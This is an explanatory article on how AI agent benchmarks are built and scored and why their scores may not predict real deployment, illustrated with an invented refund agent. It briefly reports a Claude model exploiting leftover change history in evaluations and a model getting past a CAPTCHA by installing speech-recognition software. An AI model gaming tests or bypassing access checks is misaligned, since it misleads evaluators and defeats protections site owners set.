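# Judging AI agent benchmarks against real use: comparison systems, perturbation sets and the limits of passing tests

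## What an agent benchmark measures and how readers use the score

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as search, code or a company's database. For example, an agent might find a customer's order, check it against the returns policy and issue the refund. A chatbot that answers one question with one reply is not an agent. An agent benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, with an environment and a grader, that evaluators use to score agents. The environment is the simulated setting where the agent acts, such as a copy of a shop's database. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent completed a task. Evaluators usually report the result as one percentage.

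Benchmarks are popular because software can run them repeatedly without involving real customers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency, they can be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. Most problems arise when readers take a percentage score as a forecast of how the agent will perform in deployment, meaning its use for real users or real work, which has its own tasks, tools, budgets and supervision.

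### One run, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service, with 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each task specifies what a customer wants, the starting state of a database, and the state in which the database should end up. For example, a customer might want a refund for a new kettle that arrived broken.

Before the run begins, the evaluators' software restores the database to its starting state. Leftovers from earlier attempts can contain hints. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes internal tests in which the company's Claude model gained an unfair advantage by reading the change history of previous attempts.

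The harness then gives the model the company's policy, a list of tools such as "look up order" and "issue refund", and the customer's opening message. The harness is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and retries (some papers call it a "scaffold"). The model either writes to the customer or requests a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it on the database and adds the result to the model's input. If it writes to the customer, the text goes to the simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer from a written description, and the reply comes back to the agent. This loop continues until the conversation ends or the run reaches its length limit.

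Yao and colleagues graded each attempt with a program that compares the final database with the correct state on record. The program checks the database rather than the conversation because an agent may say it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. Each attempt earns a 1 or a 0, and the average across tasks is the score. Because a model's output varies from run to run, careful evaluators run the agent on each task several times. This also lets them measure consistency, which is whether the agent gets the same outcome each time.

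As Anthropic points out, the score measures the model and the harness working together. It also depends heavily on what the grader counts as success. Anthropic describes a refund test that checks whether the agent closed the ticket, paid the refund, verified the customer's identity, kept the amount within a limit and finished in ten turns, while another model judges whether it showed empathy. Removing any one of these checks may raise the score without any change in the agent. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) separates three questions that a single score combines: whether the agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy, and whether it was right to commit to the action. For example, an agent that refunds a kettle six months after the deadline has handled the task but broken the policy.

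Tasks and graders can also be wrong. The *Benchmark* page of HAL, Princeton's leaderboard for agents, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks from Yao and colleagues, including incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a finding that agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks, presumably because the right response to many of those customers is to change nothing. Errors can also lower scores. Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's older models, went from 42% to 95% on a benchmark after Anthropic staff repaired the tasks and the grading and moved the model to a less restrictive harness.

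### An invented example: the refund agent

In this invented example, a vendor wants to sell a shop an agent that handles refund requests. The vendor's evaluators ran the agent on 200 test requests, and it completed 176 (88%). They also ran a baseline, the system they compare the agent against, and it completed 152 (76%). Both percentages are clean accuracy, the share of tasks a system completes when nobody has altered the tests.

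The evaluators then altered the tests. A perturbation is a deliberate change to a test under which the agent should still succeed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe three common kinds. A tool can fail, as when a database does not answer in time. The environment can change in a way that keeps its meaning, such as a new date format. The customer can also reword a request, saying "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Moving the purchase date past the refund deadline would not be a perturbation, because it changes the correct response.

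The vendor's perturbation set (all the perturbations used in one evaluation) contains five kinds. Averaged over the five, the refund agent completed 79% of requests and the baseline 72%. Evaluators use such figures to estimate robustness, which is how well an agent keeps performing when conditions change. An agent may handle every rewording its testers can think of and still fail when the payment system is down, so the word "robust", in a sales brochure for example, has no definite meaning unless the conditions are stated.

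The vendor also reports that in 100 safety tests, made up of 20 requests in five versions each, the refund agent issued no refunds that the shop's policy forbids.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that an average score cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. The refund agent's 24 failures might all be on requests it will never manage, perhaps ones involving gift cards, and the shop could send those to a clerk. Or any request might have about a one in eight chance of failing, and then a clerk can't know which ones to watch. The average also doesn't reflect how serious a failure is. A badly formatted confirmation and a deleted customer record each count as one failed task out of 200.

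### What the buyer is tempted to conclude

A shopkeeper who sees these figures will probably expect the agent to complete 88% of the shop's requests. That would be true only if the 200 test requests resembled a random draw from the shop's own, and the agent had the same tools, policy and limits in the shop as in the test. NIST's *New Report*, an introduction to the agency's statistical guidance on benchmarks, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", or performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", or performance across the wider set of similar questions. The shopkeeper wants to know the agent's generalized accuracy, but the vendor measured its benchmark accuracy.

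If the 200 requests were a random draw, the standard error of the 88% score would be √(0.88 × 0.12 / 200), or about 2.3 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is roughly twice that, so the agent's success rate on all such requests could easily be 84% or 92%. This margin covers only chance variation in which requests were drawn. It does not cover the difference between those requests and what a particular shop's customers ask for, and benchmark designers seldom draw at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, not all of them for agents, and found random sampling in 17%. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

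Readers can conclude from a benchmark lead that an agent is better than the alternative only if the baseline is what the shop would otherwise use, set up with equal care and resources, and the lead is too large to be an accident of which requests were in the test. A shop that now employs two experienced clerks can't learn from a 12-point lead over other software whether the agent would do better than they do. NIST also warns that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions, but not once the analysis accounts for those questions being a sample.

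The claim "it is safe and robust" would need perturbations and safety tests that cover the problems the shop will face, and enough independent tests to rule out a failure rate the shop could not accept. Rabanser and colleagues limit their robustness measures to natural variation and incidental faults, and exclude deliberate attacks. That is reasonable for a study of reliability, but a good score on those measures is no evidence of how the agent would handle a customer who tries to trick it into paying twice. The researchers also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

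### Validity

These conditions are all questions of validity, a term from educational and psychological testing. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion that a reader draws from it, so a benchmark can only be valid for a particular conclusion. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score is reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The further a conclusion is from what the evaluators measured, the more evidence the reader needs. The refund agent's 88% is good evidence about how it would handle another 200 requests from the same source, much weaker evidence about how it would handle a particular shop's Christmas rush, and hardly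 any evidence about its skill at customer service in general.

Two forms of validity matter most for a decision to deploy. One is content validity, which is how well the benchmark's tasks cover the real work. A customer-service benchmark can fall short on this even if every task is sound. By early 2026 leading models routinely completed more than 80% of the tasks in the older settings, including the shop and the airline, of the benchmark by Yao and colleagues. Sierra, the company behind that benchmark, then released *τ-knowledge*, which added a bank whose products and internal procedures fill 698 documents. The agent has to search these while it talks to the customer. The best model at the launch in March completed 25.5% of the tasks at the first attempt, and GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%. Searching was only part of the difficulty, since even models given the right documents directly at launch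 completed at most about 40%. Newer models have come out since and these figures will date, but the 80% figure would have badly misled a shop whose refund rules are scattered across old manuals.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a benchmark score predicts results in use. However realistic the tasks look, establishing it requires data from outside the benchmark, and such data are scarce. Only 31% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. The available evidence gives some reason for caution. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 deployments, in fields such as education and healthcare, where systems with strong benchmark results failed to be useful in practice. In software, project maintainers sometimes reject code changes that pass all the tests. These cases show that a system can score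 highly and still disappoint in use, but not how often this happens.

### Who reads the score

How much evidence readers need from a benchmark depends on the decision they are making. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against them. Academic researchers mostly found public benchmarks adequate for tracking progress. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method helps can use artificial tasks, as long as the old and new methods are tested on the same ones. People in product and policy jobs often found the scores insufficient, and many used their own tests. Across all the groups, a low score could stop a deployment, but a high score did not guarantee one.

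It makes sense for a buyer to reject an agent because of a bad score but not to accept one on a good score alone. If the refund agent had failed half of some easy requests, the shop could have rejected it without asking how realistic they were. After a good score, the shop still has to find out how the agent would perform in real use and whom its failures would affect. Mondal and Bhardwaj invent a company that is about to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant because of an 89% benchmark score and a claim of 32% faster work. Under the usual evaluation, the company would deploy it. They then list the people the decision affects, from junior engineers to security staff to the software's end users, and each group needs a different measurement. For the shop, the list would include the clerks who take over conversations the agent has mishandled.

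Developers read the score differently because they can change the agent. Anthropic distinguishes capability tests from regression tests. Capability tests should start with a low pass rate so that the team has something to improve. Regression tests check that the agent still handles what it used to handle, so it should pass them nearly every time. A score of 88% means that the team will soon need harder tasks if it comes from a capability test, but that something has broken if it comes from a regression test.

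Regulators can use benchmark scores to help decide a model's legal category. Article 51 of the EU AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for classifying AI models by systemic risk, and a higher classification brings heavier obligations. Salaudeen and colleagues worry that such a classification becomes meaningless, and gives a false sense of security, if the benchmarks do not capture the risk itself. A regulator who misreads a score can do more harm than a buyer who does, because the mistake can release a developer from duties that protect the public.

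## Stating which system and which conditions a score covers

The first step in judging or designing an evaluation is to write down what the evaluators tested. Two people can read the refund agent's 88% score and disagree about whether it describes a language model, the vendor's whole product, or that product running on the particular servers the vendor used.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that "agent performance" covers several different questions. An evaluator may want to know which of two models works better in the same harness, which of two complete agents works better under the same rules, or whether either result holds when conditions change in ways the evaluator declared in advance. They compare testing models in a shared harness to testing engines on a bench, and testing complete agents to timing Formula 1 laps.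 A lap time is a valid measurement, but it also depends on the driver, tyres and strategy, so a faster lap doesn't prove a better engine.

What a score measures depends on what counts as the system under test (the candidate boundary) and how evaluators treat everything else (the condition policy). If the candidate is a model, its prompts, memory and tools are part of the test set-up, but if the candidate is a complete agent, they are part of the candidate and each competitor may choose its own. Evaluators can hold the remaining conditions fixed, match them as closely as possible, or vary them deliberately over a list drawn up beforehand. If two runs differ in any other way, evaluators cannot tell whether that difference caused the result.

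Which tests make sense also depends on the system's boundary. Rewriting the system prompt is a fair way to test a model's stability, but rewriting the refund agent's prompt produces a different agent, because the prompt is part of that agent.

The candidate being tested can be the harness itself. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which tests harnesses on medical tasks, clearly defines a harness as including prompts, tool formats, retry rules and stopping rules. The evaluators hold the tasks, the model version, the software that runs the model and the deadline fixed.

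Zhu and colleagues want evaluators to answer four questions before they report a score. The refund agent's answers would look like this:

1. Is the candidate a model tested through a reference harness, or a complete agent? The vendor sells a complete agent.
2. Which components are fixed, which belong to the candidate, and which do the evaluators vary? The model, prompts and retry rules belong to the agent. The 200 requests, the refund policy and the grader are fixed. The five kinds of perturbation vary.
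3. Does the result describe one set of conditions, or is it a claim about robustness across several? The 88% describes unaltered tests. The 79% is a claim about robustness.
4. Which other results have compatible targets and conditions? The baseline's 76% does, if the baseline faced the same requests, policy and limits. A rival vendor's score on its own requests does not.

The answer to the fourth question can change over time. If the evaluators repair some faulty requests, older scores may no longer be comparable with new ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend running a few systems on both versions to see how much the scores change.

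### A gap between 62 and 58

Zhu and colleagues give the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same harness under the same limits, the four-point gap is the effect of swapping one model for the other in that harness. If each ran inside an agent tuned for it, the scores show only that one finished agent beat another, and the gap could come from the model, the harness, or how well the two fit together.

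Suppose someone now runs the two missing combinations and gets these invented scores:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 56 |
| Model B | 64 | 58 |

Model B scores two points higher than model A in either harness, and harness 1 adds six points to either model's score. The published comparison tested model A in harness 1 and model B in harness 2, so model A looked better, 62 to 58. A developer who took those scores as a ranking of models would build on the weaker one. A shop choosing between the two finished agents would still be right to choose model A in harness 1.

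A four-point difference may also be due to chance. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

### How the harness and the machines change a score

Every candidate needs the benchmark's own instructions, such as the shop's refund policy. The harness adds other text, such as worked examples, a planning routine or a description of how to call each tool. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reports how often small models wrote a tool call that the software could execute. Adding a plain list of tools and a call format to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's rate from 59% to 89%. Moving the tool descriptions entirely into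 plain text lowered Llama-3.2's rate from 60% to 44%, because it bypassed that model's built-in format. The margins are wide, with eight runs per model, but the same prompt clearly doesn't suit every model.

Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness drops or summarises older parts. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a minimal coding harness and added one component at a time, testing on 200 tasks that each require the agent to write a whole program. Compressing the history cut the text sent to two models by 54% and 77% and lowered their scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it removed requirements the models still needed. Similarly, a refund agent with heavy compression might lose a customer's remark from twenty messages earlier that the kettle was a gift. Adding dedicated tools for reading and editing files raised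 the scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points.

A model requests a tool by writing text in a set format, which a program called a parser turns into an action. If the parser doesn't recognize the format, no tool runs, and the log looks as though the model chose not to act. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, kept the weights of one small, older model fixed and replaced only the software that formats its prompts and reads its calls. Its score on a set of simple function-calling tasks rose from 0.00 to 0.96. On the 115 shop tasks of τ-bench, executed tool calls rose from 0 to 636, but solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10, which could be chance. As with the airline tasks, an agent can pass a few of these by doing nothing. Tang and Zheng describe a similar problem, in which a server refused every request involving tools for two models. Their harness logged the refusals as ordinary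 replies, so an analyst who didn't check would have scored both models at 0%, even though neither had run.

The harness also determines what happens after a failure. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, describe two runs in which the model Kimi K3, while editing an image, made the same mistake of running a command that waits forever for input. One harness cut the command off after 300 seconds and sent the model a timeout message. The model then found the mistake and finished the task in 11 minutes. The other harness had no such limit, so the run sat idle until its 40-minute deadline and scored zero.

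Persistence can raise a score in ways a buyer wouldn't want. In another of their cases, GPT-6 Astra reached a CAPTCHA, a check meant to keep automated programs out, and asked the user to complete it. Two harnesses ended the run there, with a score of 0. A third sent its standard message to continue, and the model installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version and scored 1. Most businesses would probably prefer the run that scored 0. They would probably also prefer a refund agent that passes a doubtful claim to a clerk, even if that scored 0.

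An inference engine is the software that runs a model's weights to generate text. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared six engines, holding weights, prompts and hardware constant. In the worst case, one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%. These were small models answering questions rather than agents, and the ranking of models seldom changed. In an agent, though, one different word early on can lead to a different tool call and a different conversation. Buyers of a hosted model usually can't see which engine it uses. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), found that some providers replace a model's weights under the same name without notice, so a score also needs a date.

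A score also depends on the computing resources the agent is given. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment that ran one Claude model in one harness on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Only the memory and processing power varied, in six steps from a strict limit at the recommended level to no limit. Over that range, the score rose by 6 points and the rate of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. Up to three times the recommended level, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, they let the agent use heavier methods, such as installing large statistics packages, which made the test easier. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless evaluators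 have documented and matched their set-ups. A refund agent needs little memory, but a time limit could matter a lot if the model responds slowly at busy hours.

### Whether the model or the harness matters more

Factorial studies, which run every model in every harness, can separate the model's effect from the harness's. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, tested three models in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice each. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. They also report that in six of nine comparisons, two models swapped places when the harness changed, but three of those six swaps depend on a gap of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. They chose models of similar strength and harnesses that ranged from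 deliberately bare to fully equipped, which made a large harness effect likely.

Li and colleagues found that the ranking of two models reversed when the harness changed. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 and GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in the OpenHands harness, but in the PI harness Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. They counted one run per task, so Claude's five-task lead could be luck, but its 19-task deficit is unlikely to be.

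Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* and reached the opposite conclusion. They tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, running each model in both a general-purpose harness and its vendor's own harness. The spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. But the models ranged from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and models that far apart in capability will differ in almost any harness.

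*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) helps to reconcile these results. It ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 work tasks. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harness differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For the small Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points. Models with higher average scores were generally less sensitive to the harness, and no harness was best for all ten. So a buyer choosing between a weak model and a strong one can mostly ignore the harness, as long as it works properly with both. But when models are nearly equal, as on a typical shortlist, the harness can determine their ranking.

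### For and against a fixed harness

The obvious remedy is to run all models in one reference harness. Otherwise a developer can't tell whether the new model or a new retry rule raised the score. This was rare when Kapoor and colleagues built HAL. They found that only two of its nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the models on their list in the same harness. They then made 21,730 runs with nine models for about $40,000, so the cost is no great obstacle.

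No reference harness is neutral, as Zhu and colleagues accept. If the evaluators at Li's laboratory had standardised on PI, GPT would have led Claude by 30 points, but on OpenHands GPT would have trailed by 8. The vendor's own harness isn't a safe default either, since OpenAI's Codex didn't give GPT its highest score on any of their three benchmarks. A reference harness may also be one that nobody deploys. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own benchmarks, points out that assessing the most advanced capabilities requires leading products such as Claude Code, which makes results somewhat harder to reproduce. But a product built around one model is a poor reference for rival models, because the test would partly measure how well they fit somebody else's design.

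Evaluators who want to rank models should therefore use at least two harnesses. Zhang and colleagues set the minimum at two models in two harnesses and ask evaluators to report whether the order changes. A shop buying an agent has less use for a reference harness, because it will run the vendor's agent as it comes. Holding the harness fixed becomes useful when the vendor wants to replace the agent's model with a cheaper one. The shop can then ask for both models' results on the same requests in the vendor's harness.

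### Rewriting "our refund agent is robust"

The vendor's sentence leaves out the agent's version, the conditions and the result. Zhu and colleagues suggest that robustness claims state the candidate's lowest and highest scores across a declared set of conditions. They also ask for the versions of everything involved, the limits and retry rules, the scoring method and the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues propose publishing a "harness card" with the score to give the details of the harness.

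The range matters because the refund agent's 79% average could come from five results near 79%, or from four at 85% and one at 55%. If the 55% was for failed payment systems, a shop with an unreliable payment provider should know. The claim also has to name what the vendor left out, since no list of perturbations covers everything a shop will meet. With a few more invented details, an honest version would be:

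> Release 3 of our refund agent uses the model, prompts and retry rules listed on the attached card. In October it completed 88% of 200 test requests when we altered nothing, and an average of 79% under five kinds of alteration that we listed before testing. The card gives the result for each kind. All runs used one shop's refund policy, a copy of its database, a simulated customer and a limit of 30 steps, and we ran each test once. We did not test other refund policies, languages other than English, or customers who try to deceive the agent.

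## Comparing the test conditions with real use

Once the vendor has stated its test conditions, a buyer can compare them with the conditions in which the agent will work. The buyer first describes the deployment's tasks, users, tools, supervision and budget, then writes the benchmark's conditions beside them and notes whether each difference probably raises or lowers the score. The size of the effect is usually unknown, but the direction is sometimes enough for a decision.

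The description should come from records, because managers tend to remember the unusual cases. A shop could draw 100 refund requests at random from last year's messages and note what each customer wanted, what information was missing at the start, which systems the clerk opened and how long it took. For the refund agent, the comparison might look like this (the details are invented):

| | Vendor's test | The shop | The test score is probably |
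|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | One request per conversation | Often two or three at once | Too high |
| Users | A simulated customer who gives the order number at once | Real customers, who often don't have it | Too high |
| Tools | A clean copy of one database | Two systems, with old orders and adverts in the results | Too high |
| Supervision | None | A clerk checks each case before it closes | Too low, if the clerk catches mistakes |
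| Budget | 30 steps | 15 steps | Too high |

If the shop needs the agent to complete 90% of requests without help, it can rule the agent out now. The agent completed only 88% in the test, and every difference except supervision makes its work harder in the shop. If the shop needs only 70%, the table isn't enough to decide, because four modest differences could add up to a large one. The shop would have to find out how large each one is.

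### Supervision and budget

Most benchmarks leave an agent to work alone until it finishes or reaches a limit. In 2025, at least, deployed agents often worked under closer supervision. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results are based on the interviews and on 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

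Of the 60 people who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent ran at most about ten before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, the developers had laid out the sequence of work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks. The teams deliberately gave up some capability to make the agent easier to control.

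Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check the agent's output and 52% used a language model as a judge (they could choose more than one method). Among the interviewed teams, 15 of 20 (75%) had no benchmark of their own. They compared versions on live users, collected feedback and watched the system in use. The 75% figure covers only the interviewed teams, not the 86 surveyed systems.

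These numbers are rough. Even if the 60 people were a random sample, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The sample wasn't random, because Pan and colleagues began their interviews with large technology companies in their own professional network and distributed the survey through events linked to Berkeley, online groups and social media. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. The study also covers only agents that reached a pilot or production, so it can't show how failed projects differed. The researchers offer the figures as qualitative evidence about how developers work, rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Models have improved since, and teams may now let agents run for longer. A buyer should therefore compare the benchmark with its own rules for supervision rather than with the 68%.

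When an agent is tested alone, its score doesn't show how many mistakes would reach customers if a person checked its work. The refund agent failed 24 of 200 requests when it worked alone. Suppose a clerk checks each case before it closes and catches three quarters of the mistakes. Only 6 of the 200 would then reach a customer, or 3% instead of 12%. But at two minutes a case, the clerk would spend 6 hours and 40 minutes checking, which the agent's 88% success rate doesn't reflect. The clerk may also catch fewer mistakes after a month of approving cases that are nearly all correct. A shop that plans to use supervision should test the agent and the clerk together.

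The vendor's records may already show how a smaller step budget would affect the score. If 160 of the agent's 176 successful runs took 15 steps or fewer, a 15-step limit would lower the score to roughly 80%. This is an estimate, because an agent that knows about the shorter limit may work differently. Time limits can also make the score too low or too high. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 66% of the 53 people who answered could accept a response time of minutes or longer, so a benchmark with a tight deadline would underrate their agents. But five of the 20 interviewed teams needed responses in real time, for example from agents that talk to customers by phone, and a benchmark without a deadline would overrate theirs.

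### Tasks

A benchmark may leave out the buyer's kind of work altogether. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, looked for such gaps across the US labour market. They collected 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and sampled 10,288 of them. They used the language model GPT-5 to match each sampled task to the relevant entries in O\*NET, a US government database of 1,016 occupations. Two human annotators checked 90 of the matches, and their agreement with the model was about 90%.

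Together the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the work domains and 85.4% of the skills. Those figures are generous, since one matching task is enough to cover a domain. The tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, which the researchers calculate accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management received 1.4% of the matches and law 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. The benchmarks also focus on getting information and working with computers, and include little of the interaction with other people that most jobs require. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience, because programming tasks are easy to specify and a program can check the answers.

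A shop doesn't need to know whether benchmarks cover legal work. Mapping benchmarks to work domains matters more for broad claims, such as a vendor's statement that its agent "handles office work" because it scores well on several benchmarks. SWE-bench, a collection of software problems, covered 13% of the work domains. GDPval, the broadest single benchmark, covered 47.8% with only 220 tasks, so a benchmark's breadth depends more on how its designers choose tasks than on how many they include.

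A task can also come from the right job but be too simple. In the same study, 27% of tasks needed only one skill, and success rates fell sharply as tasks involved more steps, even in software, where agents did best. If most test requests are simple returns, but many of the shop's customers want to return one item, exchange another and change their address, the score will be too high.

The steps a test leaves out can be the ones that cause trouble. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) draws on public administration research to set six criteria for benchmarks that public bodies could use. The tasks should be realistic, come from the public sector or face the same legal demands, and form whole processes in which one step depends on another. The benchmark should also report cost and fairness between groups of people. The whole-process criterion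 is partly a response to past failures, such as the Dutch benefits scandal and MIDAS, Michigan's automated system for unemployment benefits. Studies of those cases often found that officials had concentrated on the decision and neglected the work before and after it. In the shop, a test that covers only the refund decision would miss an agent that applies the refund rules correctly to the wrong customer's order.

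Rystrøm and colleagues then screened 1,304 papers about agent benchmarks, using a language model whose work experts validated. No benchmark met all six criteria, and the largest gaps were in relevance to the public sector and in the metrics reported. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a benchmark could meet five criteria and still fail, and the researchers set out an ideal without asking whether anyone could afford to build it. A council buying an agent to answer housing queries would learn more by checking which criteria a particular benchmark misses.

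If the test includes the right kinds of task in the wrong proportions, the buyer can correct the score by reweighting the success rate for each kind. Suppose the vendor's 200 requests were 150 simple returns, of which the agent completed 141 (94%), and 50 complicated ones, of which it completed 35 (70%), giving the 88% overall. If the shop's records show that half of its requests are complicated, the estimate becomes 0.5 × 94 + 0.5 × 70 = 82%. The correction assumes that the vendor and the shop mean the same thing by "complicated". It also can't account for kinds of request that the test left out. If no test request involved a gift card, for example, there is no success rate for gift cards to reweight.

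### Users

A simulated customer may not behave like a real one. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this matters on the shop tasks of τ-bench. It first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate over all 115 tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-4o and Kimi-K2-Thinking in between. Part of this difference may be chance, since each figure is an average of three runs that varied by a few points.

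The researchers then replaced the simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 tasks based on how many times the agent had completed each one in five simulated runs, with three tasks for each count from zero to five. Each participant did four of these tasks, reading instructions that described what the customer wanted and then talking to the agent.

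The simulated success rate across the 18 tasks was 50% because of how the researchers chose them. The rate with US participants was close, at 45.2%, but only because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks where the simulated rate was 0%, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and on tasks where the simulated rate was 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. The average absolute gap between the two rates across difficulty levels, weighted by the number of human conversations, was 15.1 percentage points.

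Luck may explain part of the gap on the hardest tasks. An agent that failed a task five times out of five may have been unlucky, and might do better in another five runs with the same simulator. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the fall from 60% to 39%.

The simulation was also less accurate for some groups than for others. The average gap between simulated and real results was 11.7 points for participants who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 points for those who spoke African American Vernacular English, a dialect used by many Black Americans. The first group succeeded 50.6% of the time and the second 39.4%. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates of the two groups differed by almost 19 points, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were that age. The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. Testing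 with a single simulated customer would not have shown the gap between dialects, so a shop should look at results for the groups it serves.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. They had 451 people play the customer across all 165 shop and airline tasks and compared the results with those from 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. Its success rate was below 63.6% with four models trained specifically to imitate people, apparently because they were bad at following the instructions they were given as customers.

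The transcripts help explain the difference. Simulated customers tend to give their name, email address and order number in the first message, while a person might say only that they need help with a return. In the same study, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o playing the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, who also complained more when things went wrong. Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated customers were more polite than people, and that their conversations failed for different reasons. When they read 45 failed conversations of each kind, they blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. Human customers more often misunderstood something or left out part of the request.

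Some of those human errors may come from the set-up. Participants in both studies played customers from written instructions, and someone who has only read that they want to return a kettle and a lamp is more likely to forget the lamp than someone with a broken lamp at home. Real customers may also be angrier or more persistent than paid participants. So 63.6% isn't the true rate for real customers either, but the direction of the difference is what a shop would expect from customers who volunteer less information.

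Telling the simulator to behave more like a person does not reliably fix the problem. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one model's instructions using their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits moved closer to people's, but the agent's success rates with it moved further from its success rates with people, and the overall likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The vendor could more usefully run its 200 requests with two or three different simulators and report the range. Even if the simulators agreed, the shop would still need some conversations with people, because simulators share many of the same habits.

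### Tools

A benchmark's tools usually return exactly what the agent asked for, whereas real tools return warnings, adverts and undocumented codes. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and three universities, introduces WildAGTEval, a benchmark that deliberately adds such complications. Each of the agent's tools is a function in an API, the interface through which one program uses another. The benchmark has 300 conversations and 86 functions for jobs such as controlling devices and finding recipes.

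The researchers add eight kinds of complication. Four are in the descriptions the agent reads, such as an unusual format for tracking numbers ("UPS-16" rather than "16") or two functions with confusingly similar names. Four are in what comes back from a call, such as irrelevant results or an error message. By the researchers' count, τ-bench includes only one of the eight, calls that must come in a fixed order. (Choosing which tool failures to inject is part of designing a perturbation set.)

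The researchers tested ten models, all from 2025 or earlier. To isolate each complication, they gave each model a correct conversation up to a certain point and compared its next call with and without the complication. Unusual formats lowered the average accuracy of calls from 66.3% to 58.5%, and confusing function names lowered it from 48.0% to 43.4%. Irrelevant information lowered it most, from 59.8% to 47.0%. The paper reports this last drop as 27.3%, which is the 12.8-point difference divided by the lower score. Dividing by the score without the irrelevant information, as most readers would expect, gives 21%.

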